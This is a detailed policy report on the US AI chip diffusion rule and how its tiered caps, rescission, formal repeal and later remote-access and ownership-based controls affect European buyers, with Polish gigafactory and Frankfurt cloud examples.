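The regulation was inconsistent about licenses when a company was based in one tier and its data center was in the other. One clause said BIS would presume approval if the buyer was either located or based in tier 1. The next said BIS would apply the country allocation to shipments to tier 2 countries and to companies based there. Both clauses covered a German company's data center in Warsaw and a Polish company's data center in Berlin. BIS planned to count licensed chips by destination, and Germany had no allocation to use up, so the Polish company had a fair argument that the cap did not apply to it in Berlin, though a bank would probably have wanted more certainty before financing 10,000 chips.

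BIS also looked at a company's ultimate parent. If a Czech group had bought a data center company in Munich, the Munich company would have lost the tier 1 exception, even if its building, staff and customers had stayed the same. A group whose top holding company was in Luxembourg might have had to find out whether BIS considered it based there. Investors from the seventeen countries would therefore have been less attractive buyers for any European company that needed many chips.

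Services and workers could move between the two groups of member states more easily than hardware could. A company in Vienna could have rented chips in Frankfurt for any lawful purpose except training a closed model above BIS's threshold. A Polish engineer with a permanent job at a French laboratory could have worked with the laboratory's most advanced model weights, because BIS did not require tier 1 companies to get a license before releasing weights to regular employees who were foreign nationals.

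### How close Poland was to its cap

Poland was far below the limit in January 2025. PISM estimated that the country had about 5,000 advanced AI chips, or 10 percent of its allocation, mostly in universities and research centers. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital affairs minister, said Poland was using less than 10 percent, according to the English-language news site Notes from Poland (2025).

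These percentages compare Poland's existing stock with the cap, but chips exported before 2025 did not count toward it. Poland could have added the full 49,900 H100 equivalents to the 5,000 chips it had, making its stock about eleven times as large by the end of 2027.

Poland's planned public spending would not have bought enough chips to come close to the cap either. In November 2024 the government announced that it would invest 1 billion zloty (€235 million) in AI, including work on a Polish language model. CSIS's cost estimate for the allocation implies a price of about $25,000 per H100. At that price, the whole sum would have bought fewer than 10,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff.

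Standerski therefore expected no effect on Polish AI in 2025 or 2026 but called the limit a long-term problem. PISM agreed. It thought 50,000 advanced chips would probably be enough to train an effective generative model, but that private companies in tier 2 would eventually need more chips to produce leading models and might have to import such models instead. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, read the rule as a message that tier 2 countries should forget about building their own superintelligence.

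Private investors were more likely than the Polish state to reach the cap. Microsoft reportedly bought 485,000 chips of the H100's generation in 2024, nearly ten times what Poland could have licensed in three years. Countries could not pool their allocations. The seventeen had about 848,000 H100 equivalents between them, but Poland could not have used Malta's share, which was as large as its own, for a bigger site.

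### A gigafactory in Poland

The EU wants to build "AI gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 top-class AI chips each. Suppose a Polish company had planned one in Poland for 2027, using Nvidia's GB300 chips. At the 60,000 TPP per chip used above, the site would have needed:

- 100,000 × 60,000 = 6 billion TPP

That is equivalent to about 379,000 H100s. The same number of B200s, which are earlier and slower chips, would have totaled 3.6 billion TPP. The table shows each version as a multiple of the limits that could have applied to it.

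| Limit | Million TPP | 100,000 GB300s | 100,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland's allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Allocation doubled by a government agreement | 1,580 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| National validated end user, end of 2027 | 5,064 | 1.2 | 0.71 |

An ordinary license would not have been enough for either version, even if Poland had given the assurances needed to double its allocation. The company would have had to become a national validated end user. It could then have owned 84,400 GB300s in 2027, 15,600 short. With B200s, it would have been about 3,300 short in the third quarter of 2026 but within the limit from October, when the cap rose again.

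The rule restricted training as well as the number of chips. An operator would have needed BIS's permission to train a closed model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which 100,000 B200s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could carry out in about 13 days. A site that complied with every cap would therefore still have needed permission for the work that such large clusters are built to do, unless its users published their models' weights.

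An American cloud company could not easily have built the site under its universal approval, which let it place no more than 7 percent of its computing power in Poland. To keep 100,000 GB300s within that share, the company would have needed the equivalent of 1.43 million GB300s in total, or about 5.4 million H100s, roughly eleven times Microsoft's reported purchases in 2024. It could have applied for national validated end user status in Poland, but it would then have faced the same limit of 84,400 GB300s.

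Two unrelated validated operators could have shared the Polish site, since each would have had its own cap. But BIS would have examined their ownership and might not have accepted two companies set up for that purpose. Moving the project to Germany under a German parent company would have been simpler, because the quantity limits would no longer have applied. The rule could therefore have determined where in Europe the largest data centers were built, even if the EU as a whole received as many chips as before.

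### Who would have reached a limit, and when

In the seventeen countries, the rule would first have affected companies that wanted to buy more than about 1,700 H100 equivalents in a year. From May 15, 2025, they would have needed a license or validated status, even if none of their country's allocation had been used. The immediate effect would have been to delay their purchases. Most universities and start-ups would have ordered too few chips to need a license.

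After that, a few large orders could have used up a country's allocation at almost any time. One commercial data center with 13,200 GB300s would have filled it, and the US would then have refused ordinary licenses to every later applicant in that country until 2028 or until the country's government secured a higher cap. Developers without validated status therefore had the most to lose, especially if a larger competitor applied first.

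Validated operators would have reached their own caps later, and only with projects on the scale of a gigafactory. The cap would still have been too low for such a site with GB300s in 2027, the last year for which BIS had set a limit. BIS planned to review the allocations every year, so a company planning a data center to open in 2028 could not have known how many chips it would be allowed to buy. Hmaidi gave the example of Portugal, which was not about to buy large data centers in 2025 but might well want them five years later.

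## European protests and the rescission of May 2025

The European Commission objected to the diffusion rule on the day BIS issued it. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the commissioners responsible for technology and trade argued that the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. They said this was also in the US interest, because the EU cooperated closely with the United States on security and was an economic opportunity, "not a security risk". They had already complained to the Biden administration, which had a week left in office, and said they looked forward to talking to the next administration.

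### What Europe asked for

In the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the three ministers objected to the exclusion of several countries from the rule's paragraph on tier 1 allies. They warned that this could artificially divide the EU's single market and hold back AI in their own countries.

Poland complained most persistently. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the decision "incomprehensible", according to Bloomberg's *EU to Raise Biden's AI Chip Curbs with Trump Administration*. By January 15 the Polish embassy had asked Washington for clarification, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). In the Polish Information Technology Society's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), three Polish technology associations asked for Poland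 to be moved to tier 1. The Biden administration never gave the Polish government a clear answer about why Poland was in tier 2, according to Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs*.

The European Parliament debated the rule with the Commission on February 11, on an oral question which also warned that the rule jeopardized the EU's common approach to AI. The procedure did not provide for a resolution, so members did not vote on a demand of their own. When Parliament's trade committee discussed the rule eight days later, some members were annoyed that the Commission knew so little about the reasons for the restrictions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy*. The Commission's representative replied that the United States had "simply not given us an explanation for their choice", although the Commission had asked.

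By then the Trump administration was in office, and Europeans hoped to change the rule before companies had to comply with it on May 15. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) had advised Poland to pursue this through its presidency of the EU Council in the first half of 2025, and to work with American companies that disliked the rule, such as Nvidia. Gawkowski raised the limits with Vice President JD Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, according to a Reuters report by Erling. In March his deputy, Dariusz Standerski, saw "a big chance" that Poland would reach tier 1. The Commission was less hopeful, and its representative told the trade committee that talks were on hold because US officials were still waiting for decisions on AI policy.

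The fullest European proposal came from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies. On January 14, 2025, it complained that the rule treated both EU members and NATO allies unequally. In its comment to BIS on May 12, it asked for a single tier 1 designation covering all 27 member states. BIS announced the end of the rule the next day.

A few Europeans saw an advantage in the restrictions. Philippe Notton runs SiPearl, a company set up to design a European supercomputer processor. In Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions*, he called the controls "very good news" because they might persuade governments to invest in European chips. He had a commercial interest in such investment, but he also acknowledged that researchers who write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, would keep buying Nvidia's chips.

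The EU made no public threat over the chip limits. According to Bloomberg, it had prepared lists of American goods to target, but these were a response to Trump's threatened tariffs. In an exchange that was also about tariffs, members of the trade committee asked about the anti-coercion instrument, an EU law that allows retaliation against economic pressure, and the Commission's representative said it was too early to discuss using it.

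### How well the European arguments met the US case

The White House defended the rule on security grounds. In a statement quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU* (2025), it cited the same dangers BIS had listed in the rule, including weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance.

BIS worried about where chips might go after a friendly buyer had received them. It did not treat Poland or Portugal as an enemy, but a loyal ally can still have a careless reseller or a Chinese-owned data center on its territory. The argument that the EU is a customer and not a security risk does not fully answer that concern. The Commission would have needed to show how well member states trace chips and punish diversion, which was hard to do while Washington refused to tell it which countries had fallen short, or in what respect.

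The single market argument was stronger because it concerned a defect in the rule, which divided an area without internal customs checks. But the same fact could have led Washington to the opposite remedy. If chips move freely among 27 countries, a cautious official might trust all of them only as much as the weakest. Euronews also noted that some European countries have their own export controls that the EU as a whole does not always share. That gave BIS a reason to judge the states individually, though it published no such judgments. DIGITALEUROPE's proposal would have ended the division within the EU, but BIS would have had to rely on every member state's enforcement at once.

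### What American companies objected to

The Commission's objections were part of a wider protest against the rule. Clarke reported in *Europe joins protests against Bidens' AI chip sales restrictions* that Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, called the rule "sweeping overreach". Bloomberg reported that Nvidia and Oracle had warned the measures could be catastrophic for the US technology industry. The 7 percent limit also threatened Oracle's planned investment in Malaysia.

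John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, told Fortune (2025) that the rule risked lasting damage to the US economy by "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis doubted that customers would turn to China, because earlier US controls on chipmaking equipment had limited what Chinese companies could produce. CSIS had reached a similar view from estimates of Huawei's output. On this evidence, the association exaggerated the immediate danger of losing customers to Chinese chipmakers. Its members still stood to lose money, because any cap that took effect would have reduced their sales.

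According to Erling, Microsoft was among the companies that urged Trump's team to ease the restrictions, arguing that they should not cover a group of US allies. Poland and the Commission wanted much the same on that point. Microsoft's position is more surprising, because large American cloud companies could have gained from the rule, which would have let them install chips in tier 2 countries faster than most local rivals.

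### What BIS announced on May 13

Two days before the compliance date, BIS issued a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed diplomatic relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to apply it. He promised an "inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

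BIS also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It did not deny that chips were leaking to China, and it issued three guidance documents on that problem the same day. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists them:

- A policy statement dealt with chips used to train AI models. Kharon, a research company, explained that sellers of American chips or cloud services might need a license if a customer used them to train or run models for companies headquartered in China.
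- Guidance for industry described how to keep supply chains from being used for diversion.
- Guidance on Chinese chips applied General Prohibition 10, the part of the EAR that forbids anyone to deal in an item knowing that it has been involved in a violation.

The guidance on Chinese chips mattered for any country looking for an alternative to Nvidia. BIS believed that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made with US technology in breach of the EAR, so a European company that bought or used them might be breaking US law itself. BIS first announced guidance that using the chips anywhere in the world was a violation. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reproduced that wording, but an updated version of the press release only alerted industry to the risks of using the chips. The guidance gave European companies a new reason to avoid Chinese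 chips when they no longer faced a limit on American ones.

Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out that the documents also called on suppliers to check their customers more thoroughly. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* advised buyers to prepare answers to the kinds of questions in the guidance. A data center in Warsaw could order as many chips as one in Frankfurt, but either might have to tell its supplier who would use them.

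A Commission spokesperson quoted by Brussels Report welcomed the decision, saying in almost the same words as BIS that the administration had recognized the damage to its relations with second-tier countries. The Polish embassy thanked the administration on X, according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*. Neither the Commission nor Poland had obtained a commitment about the replacement rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that BIS had not said when the replacement would come or what it would contain. Steptoe reported speculation that the administration might make chip access part of its trade negotiations, which could have helped countries left out of tier 1 but would also have required concessions from them.

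### Eighteen months on the books

BIS could stop enforcing the diffusion rule by announcement, but could not repeal it that way. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) told clients in May 2025 that the rule was still in effect. BIS described its own action inconsistently: it "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release but "initiated" one in the PDF. Commerce later confirmed that it had only begun the rescission, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rule removed it.

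Legally, companies had to comply with most of the scheme from May 15, 2025, and with the rest from January 2026. A German company buying chips needed to sign the certification for tier 1 buyers, and a Polish company with a large order needed a license. But BIS staff were not to pursue companies that ignored these requirements. Felice Laird, a trade compliance consultant and former Commerce official, called this "a difficult place to be legally" in Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Laird would have advised companies to comply with the rules as published. This would have taken very little effort for the German buyer, but the Polish buyer would have had to apply for a license under a system that BIS had publicly rejected.

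The formal repeal took much longer than the announcement suggested. In the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined one. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

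In the meantime, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the May 2025 press release was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has a limited period to strike it down by a special procedure. Commerce argued that the press release was only the first step toward a repeal and merely told the public how the department would use its discretion.

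GAO accepted half of that argument in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12. It agreed that the planned repeal was not yet a final decision, but found that the order not to enforce the rule was one. Agencies may decide which violations to pursue first, but Commerce had set aside every obligation in the rule, for everyone, without asking for comments or setting an end date. GAO also cited Commerce's statement to it that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was an internal matter.

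The decision weakened the assurance companies had relied on, though it did not bring the caps back, because GAO cannot make an agency enforce a rule. The law firm Pillsbury noted that BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress, and that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. It also warned that if chips had reached a Polish data center without a license the rule required, a company that later serviced or resold them might be violating the EAR too, under General Prohibition 10. Pillsbury thought companies could argue that they had relied on the press release, and advised them to keep checking their sales against the rule.

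Non-enforcement also created doubt about older controls. Belmonte's *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026) described a gap that might have let Chinese-owned companies abroad buy Nvidia's chips without a license, until BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that they needed one. Trump officials disputed that the gap had existed. Part of the confusion probably arose because the diffusion rule had replaced the text of earlier country-based license requirements with a worldwide one, so an order to ignore the new text left people unsure whether the old text applied again. Morrison Foerster described a similar lack of clarity about parts of the rule that only codified earlier guidance.

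The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after announcing the repeal. It did so in its rule on remote access to chips. The repeal removed the list of tier 1 countries, the license exceptions for allies and small orders, and the caps for validated operators, according to Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. BIS kept the exception for companies that develop and manufacture chips, along with its worldwide jurisdiction over the most advanced chips. It is taking comments until January 19, 2027, but the repeal is already in force, and BIS would have to write the tiers into the regulations again to restore them.

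The repeal does not necessarily remove liability for earlier conduct. A company that bought 10,000 chips for a Polish site in the summer of 2025 did so while the rule's text still required a license, and in theory the government could bring a case until 2030. The risk is small because the government would have to explain why it was punishing conduct it had publicly said it would not pursue, but a bank or a buyer of the data center might still ask about it.

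### Why the administration dropped the rule

The change of president made the reversal possible, but few people treated it as certain. CSIS had thought the Trump administration would more likely than not keep and expand the rule. Small Wars Journal (2025) noted a general expectation that export controls would become stricter under Trump. Both had reason to think so, since restricting China's access to technology had bipartisan support, but they perhaps wrongly assumed that a government that was tough on China would also want to ration chips to everyone else.

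The Biden administration had also made the rule easy to abandon by giving companies 120 days to comply. When the new officials decided to rescind it, nobody had yet been refused a chip or had to move a data center because of it. If the caps had been in force for two years, some cloud companies and tier 1 countries would have had investments that depended on them, and might have lobbied to keep the caps.

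AFP's *US reverses Biden-era export controls on advanced AI chips* (2025) presented the rescission as a response to countries that felt shut out. ClickOnDetroit's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* mentioned complaints from the technology industry as well as from other countries. BIS's reasons fit both accounts, because it cited the burden on companies and the damage to diplomatic relations.

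The form of the decision suggests that industry mattered more. Poland, its technology associations and DIGITALEUROPE had asked BIS to move countries into tier 1. BIS could have done that for all seventeen capped member states by adding them to one list, while keeping the caps for India, Malaysia and the other tier 2 countries. Instead it dropped the tiers, the caps and the limits on where cloud companies could build. That gave Nvidia and Oracle relief in their large markets outside Europe, which a concession to the EU would not have done. The timing also suggests that industry mattered more. In February US officials were not yet ready to negotiate with the Commission, and no European account describes a later negotiation that led to the decision.

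European pressure probably still had some effect, since allies had complained about second-tier status and the administration publicly gave that as a reason for rescinding the rule. But BIS referred to dozens of countries, and the seventeen EU members were a small part of the roughly 120 that faced limits. Israel, India and Switzerland were also in the second tier.

In Poland, credit for the reversal became an issue in the presidential election campaign. The candidate Karol Nawrocki, who had recently met Trump, wrote on X that he had urged senior White House officials to reverse the rule. Gawkowski credited the government. A commentary in The Washington Times (2025) took Nawrocki's side, but Polish Radio's Washington correspondent, Marek Wałkuski, rejected Nawrocki's claim in *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025). Wałkuski is more convincing, because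 a conversation about Poland cannot explain a decision that covered every capped country.

The Gulf states may have mattered more to the decision to rescind the rule than any European government did. On the day of the announcement, Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia and Nvidia said it would supply 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. The diffusion rule would have allocated Saudi Arabia about 13,200 of these chips over three years. A validated operator could have owned about 26,400 by the end of 2025, so the sale would still have been possible, but Humain would first have had to pass the security review, and the two governments might have had to reach an agreement. Rescinding the rule removed these obstacles. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still needed licenses for such chips, as they had before 2025, so the administration could decide how many each received and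 on what terms, without being bound by a published cap.

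## US conditions on chip sales to Europe since the rescission

Since May 2025, most European buyers have been able to order as many advanced American chips as their suppliers will sell them. The US has not replaced the old country caps with new ones. The conditions in force depend mainly on who owns the buyer and who uses the chips. Many of the other conditions appear only in promises, an abandoned draft and bills.

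| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What an EU buyer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU–US joint statement, August 2025 | Political agreement, not binding | Nothing |
| Draft worldwide license rule, early 2026 | Withdrawn in March 2026 | Nothing |
| License requirement for Chinese-owned buyers | In force since 2023, confirmed in May 2026 | Get a license if its ultimate parent is in China |
| Remote-access rule | In force since November 19, 2026 | Check who rents its chips, and get a license above a threshold |
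| GAIN AI Act, Chip Security Act, Remote Access Security Act | Bills | Nothing yet |

### The $40 billion promise

In July 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and President Trump agreed on a tariff deal, and the two sides published its terms on August 21. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centers. It also planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with US requirements, to keep chips from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States agreed to cap its tariffs on European semiconductors at 15 percent, according to Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025).

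CSIS estimated that one country's three-year allocation under the diffusion rule would cost about $1.25 billion. At that price, the seventeen capped member states could together have bought about $21 billion worth of chips under ordinary licenses. Three months after the US dropped the caps, the EU announced purchases of $40 billion, nearly twice that amount.

None of this obliges anyone to place an order. The German Marshall Fund's *Trade Explainer* (2025) describes the framework as not legally binding and its terms as open to change. In the copy the US Department of Commerce published, the two sides call the framework a first step in a process they can expand.

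The statement also sets no deadline for buying the chips and does not define whose purchases count, so it is hard to say how much of the $40 billion Europe has spent. *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), considered how the EU could reach that figure by 2028. The EU could spend far more from its own budget, or count what member states buy outside EuroHPC, the joint body through which they and the EU finance supercomputers. CEPA thought both would be difficult and that taking longer would be easiest for the EU. If private purchases counted too, American cloud companies might reach $40 billion with European data centers they were going to build anyway.

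The security clause could matter more than the money. CEPA points out that it is lopsided because the EU promises to align its safeguards with American requirements, while Washington promises only to "endeavor to facilitate" exports afterward. Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025) took this to suggest that the US would not export the chips until Europe had improved its safeguards. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, stressed instead that the deal would give Europe a "steady supply".

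Export Compliance Daily's reading fits the order of the promises but not what happened to sales. The statement created no license requirement, and ordinary EU buyers needed no license when the two sides signed it, so the US had little to facilitate. The clause would matter if BIS brought back a license requirement for Europe. US officials could then refuse applications on the ground that the EU had not kept its commitments, and the EU would struggle to dispute this because the statement does not list the requirements the EU must meet. The Commission could not meet them alone, since member states issue export licenses and investigate violations.

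In January 2026, the European Parliament suspended work on the EU's tariff cuts under the wider deal after Trump threatened European countries with new tariffs over Greenland. In April, the European Commission's public summary of the agreement, *EU-US trade deal*, still credited it with restoring stability and predictability. The chip promise did not depend on the tariff legislation, but it had no schedule or agreed buyer, so there was little to sustain it if relations worsened.

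### The draft that BIS withdrew

According to press reports in early 2026, the draft rule that BIS withdrew in March would have required a license for advanced chip exports worldwide. For orders above about 200,000 chips, the reports said, the US would have asked for security assurances from the buyer's government or investment in American AI.

If those chips were Nvidia's GB300s, at 60,000 TPP each, the comparison with the 2025 caps is:

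- Threshold in the draft: 200,000 × 60,000 = 12 billion TPP
- Country allocation for 2025–2027: 790 million TPP, about one fifteenth as much
- Highest cap for a national validated end user: 5.06 billion TPP, a little over two fifths as much

The draft would have been looser than the 2025 diffusion rule for Poland and stricter for Germany. A Polish gigafactory with 100,000 GB300s would have exceeded every cap in the diffusion rule but reached only half of the draft's top threshold. A German company could have bought unlimited chips under the diffusion rule after signing one certification, but under the draft it would have needed a license like everyone else. The draft would have answered the European complaint about a divided single market by requiring licenses in every member state, which was not what DIGITALEUROPE meant when it asked for one tier.

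The diffusion rule would have stopped a buyer at the limit, whereas the draft would apparently have let it buy more if its government gave assurances or someone paid for a project in the United States. This would have given Europeans more room to negotiate, but a Polish company's chip order might then have depended on money or promises outside the company's control.

BIS never published the draft, so no buyer had to comply with it. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a "cut-down" diffusion rule that officials might share with industry in September. The rule BIS issued in November has no general license requirement for Europe and no investment condition.

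### Chinese-owned companies in Europe

BIS requires a license to export advanced chips to any company, including one in Europe, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) traces this requirement to November 2023, before the diffusion rule, and BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that it still applies. If a Chinese group buys a robotics company in Munich, the Munich company's next order of advanced AI chips needs a license, even if it bought the same chips without one the month before.

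Joint ventures are harder to classify. BIS has not settled whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes. The May guidance uses the plural at one point, which arguably keeps the question open. A company owned equally by a French and a Chinese group therefore can't be sure whether sales to it require a license. Its supplier may well insist on one, because a violation would do the supplier more harm than a missed sale.

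BIS was more lenient about chips already in use. According to Hogan Lovells, the guidance did not, "until further notice", require data centers to stop using or servicing chips they had received without a required license. Anyone buying a Chinese-owned data center in Europe should probably still ask how its chips got there, because BIS could give that notice later.

### What counts as significant computing power

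Until November 2026, the Munich company could have rented the chips that it could not buy without a license. BIS described its new rule as a "logical extension" of the limits on Chinese buyers. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will be used in a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. In chips, that is:

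- H100s: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758
- B200s: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333
- GB300s: 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

Two hundred GB300s fill fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The 2025 exception for small orders allowed each buyer more than twice as much per year, an amount Faegre Drinker (2025) described as too small to present significant national security risks. The new threshold is lower because BIS assumes a Chinese user. Like the 2025 caps, it will allow fewer chips as chips become faster.

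The rule applies whether customers use the chips to train models or only to run them. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software online shops use to suggest products. BIS judged that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely, so a supplier can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters, foundries and data centers to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. Indirect access also counts toward the threshold, such as when a Dutch broker rents chips in Frankfurt and resells the time to a laboratory in Shanghai.

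European server makers can't avoid the rule by mixing American chips with other parts. Morrison Foerster notes that the usual 25 percent allowance for American content does not apply here.

### A cloud company in Frankfurt

Suppose a German cloud company has 20,000 H100s in Frankfurt and rents 500 of them to the European branch of a Chinese online retailer. That is 7.9 million TPP, so neither the company nor its chip supplier needs a license. If the retailer rents another 300, the total is:

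- 800 × 15,830 ≈ 12.7 million TPP

The German company is now over the threshold, though only 4 percent of its chips are in Chinese use. Putting the extra 300 in Amsterdam would not necessarily help, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centers whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as if they were one site. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to keep computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

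It is less clear whether the limit applies to the combined total if two unrelated Chinese customers rent 400 chips each. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing power for Chinese "companies", while Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, writes of computing power for "an entity". A careful provider would add the two rentals together until BIS clarifies this.

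Crossing the threshold means that the German company needs a license for the change in how it uses chips it already has, and its suppliers need one for new deliveries. Morrison Foerster describes the license requirement as covering chips for use in a data center that serves Chinese companies above the threshold, not just the chips those companies rent. Nvidia's next shipment to Frankfurt could therefore need a license even if the company had bought the chips for a German carmaker.

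The threshold is only 0.2 percent of the computing power of a gigafactory with 100,000 GB300s. An operator that rented slightly more than that to a Chinese customer could make its whole site's chip supply dependent on BIS.

BIS reviews applications case by case. Commerce has promised faster licensing to exporters it selects for its promotion program, but a cloud company that merely wants to keep a Chinese customer can't assume it will benefit. The German company has several ways to avoid applying:

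- It can write a ceiling into its contracts, for instance 700 H100s for all Chinese customers together.
- It can serve them from a separate site that it doesn't plan to expand, though that site would still need a license above the threshold.
- It can turn them away.

If the retailer uses the chips only to recommend products, the German company needs no license. To rely on this exemption, though, the company has to know what the retailer is running, which cloud companies often can't see and may have promised not to look at. The exemption no longer applies if the retailer starts training a general-purpose model on the same chips.

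For contracts that already exceeded the threshold before November 19, 2026, the provider must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by February 17, 2027 to continue the service, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also finds that BIS makes contestable claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier services of this kind. A provider that applies may therefore be disclosing a contract that BIS thinks was never lawful, even though BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions seemed to allow it.

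Some suppliers had imposed conditions before the government did. In early November, Nvidia reportedly told data center customers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Most European cloud companies would pass that test easily. The German company in the example could earn 95 percent of its revenue in Europe and still need a license, because BIS counts computing power, not sales.

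### European companies outside Europe, and governments inside it

A European company is worse off than an American one if it builds in one of the five countries that BIS considers likely routes to China. A French cloud company, for example, needs a license for advanced chips in Singapore. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that an American competitor there is exempt as long as the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption also covers American companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the French company could lose business to one of them.

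The rule also restored the older license requirements for countries on US lists for national security, missile proliferation and arms embargoes. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists Armenia, Azerbaijan and Bahrain among them. Chips for a European company's data center in these countries require a license, although it can order them for a site at home without one.

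The position of European chip designers is mostly unchanged. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips unless someone can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to rebut this presumption for designers that have a location or ultimate parent in a country that faces a license requirement. That group includes a Chinese company's design subsidiary in France, but not a French designer with French owners.

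BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. It could also blacklist the companies involved. If Chinese laboratories lost access in Malaysia and moved their work to data centers in one EU country, Washington could impose a license requirement on that country alone. This would divide the single market again, but unlike in 2025, BIS would be responding to something that had happened in that country and that its government could have prevented.

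A member state that wanted to avoid this would need to know which of its data centers serve Chinese customers and how much computing power they supply. The Commission lacked similar information when it protested against the diffusion rule. By collecting it, the Commission could make a stronger case against any new restrictions and would also do some of what the joint statement called for.

### What Congress is considering

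Members of Congress want to write several further conditions into law. The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers serve American customers before certain foreign ones. The Senate included it in its version of the 2025 defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final law. Its sponsors were mainly concerned about sales to China, so European buyers would wait longer only if Congress extended the rule to exports in general.

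BIS already applies a similar condition to some sales to China. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, sellers must show that these exports will not delay American customers' orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to US customers. Sellers don't have to show that European customers' orders will arrive on time. The limit on Chinese purchases indirectly gives European buyers some benefit, but when chips are scarce, sellers have a legal reason to fill American orders first.

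The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. One method is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. Such a check could show that a chip sold to Warsaw was not in Shenzhen, but not who was using it, because a laboratory in Shenzhen can rent a chip in Warsaw and use it remotely.

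The direct cost to an honest European buyer would probably be small. The objection is that an American law would require location checks on chips in hospitals, ministries and military sites. Buyers would want to know who runs the servers, who sees the results and whether a failed check could disable a chip. A system that only records locations would not let anyone disable chips remotely, but European governments might reasonably want that distinction written into the law.

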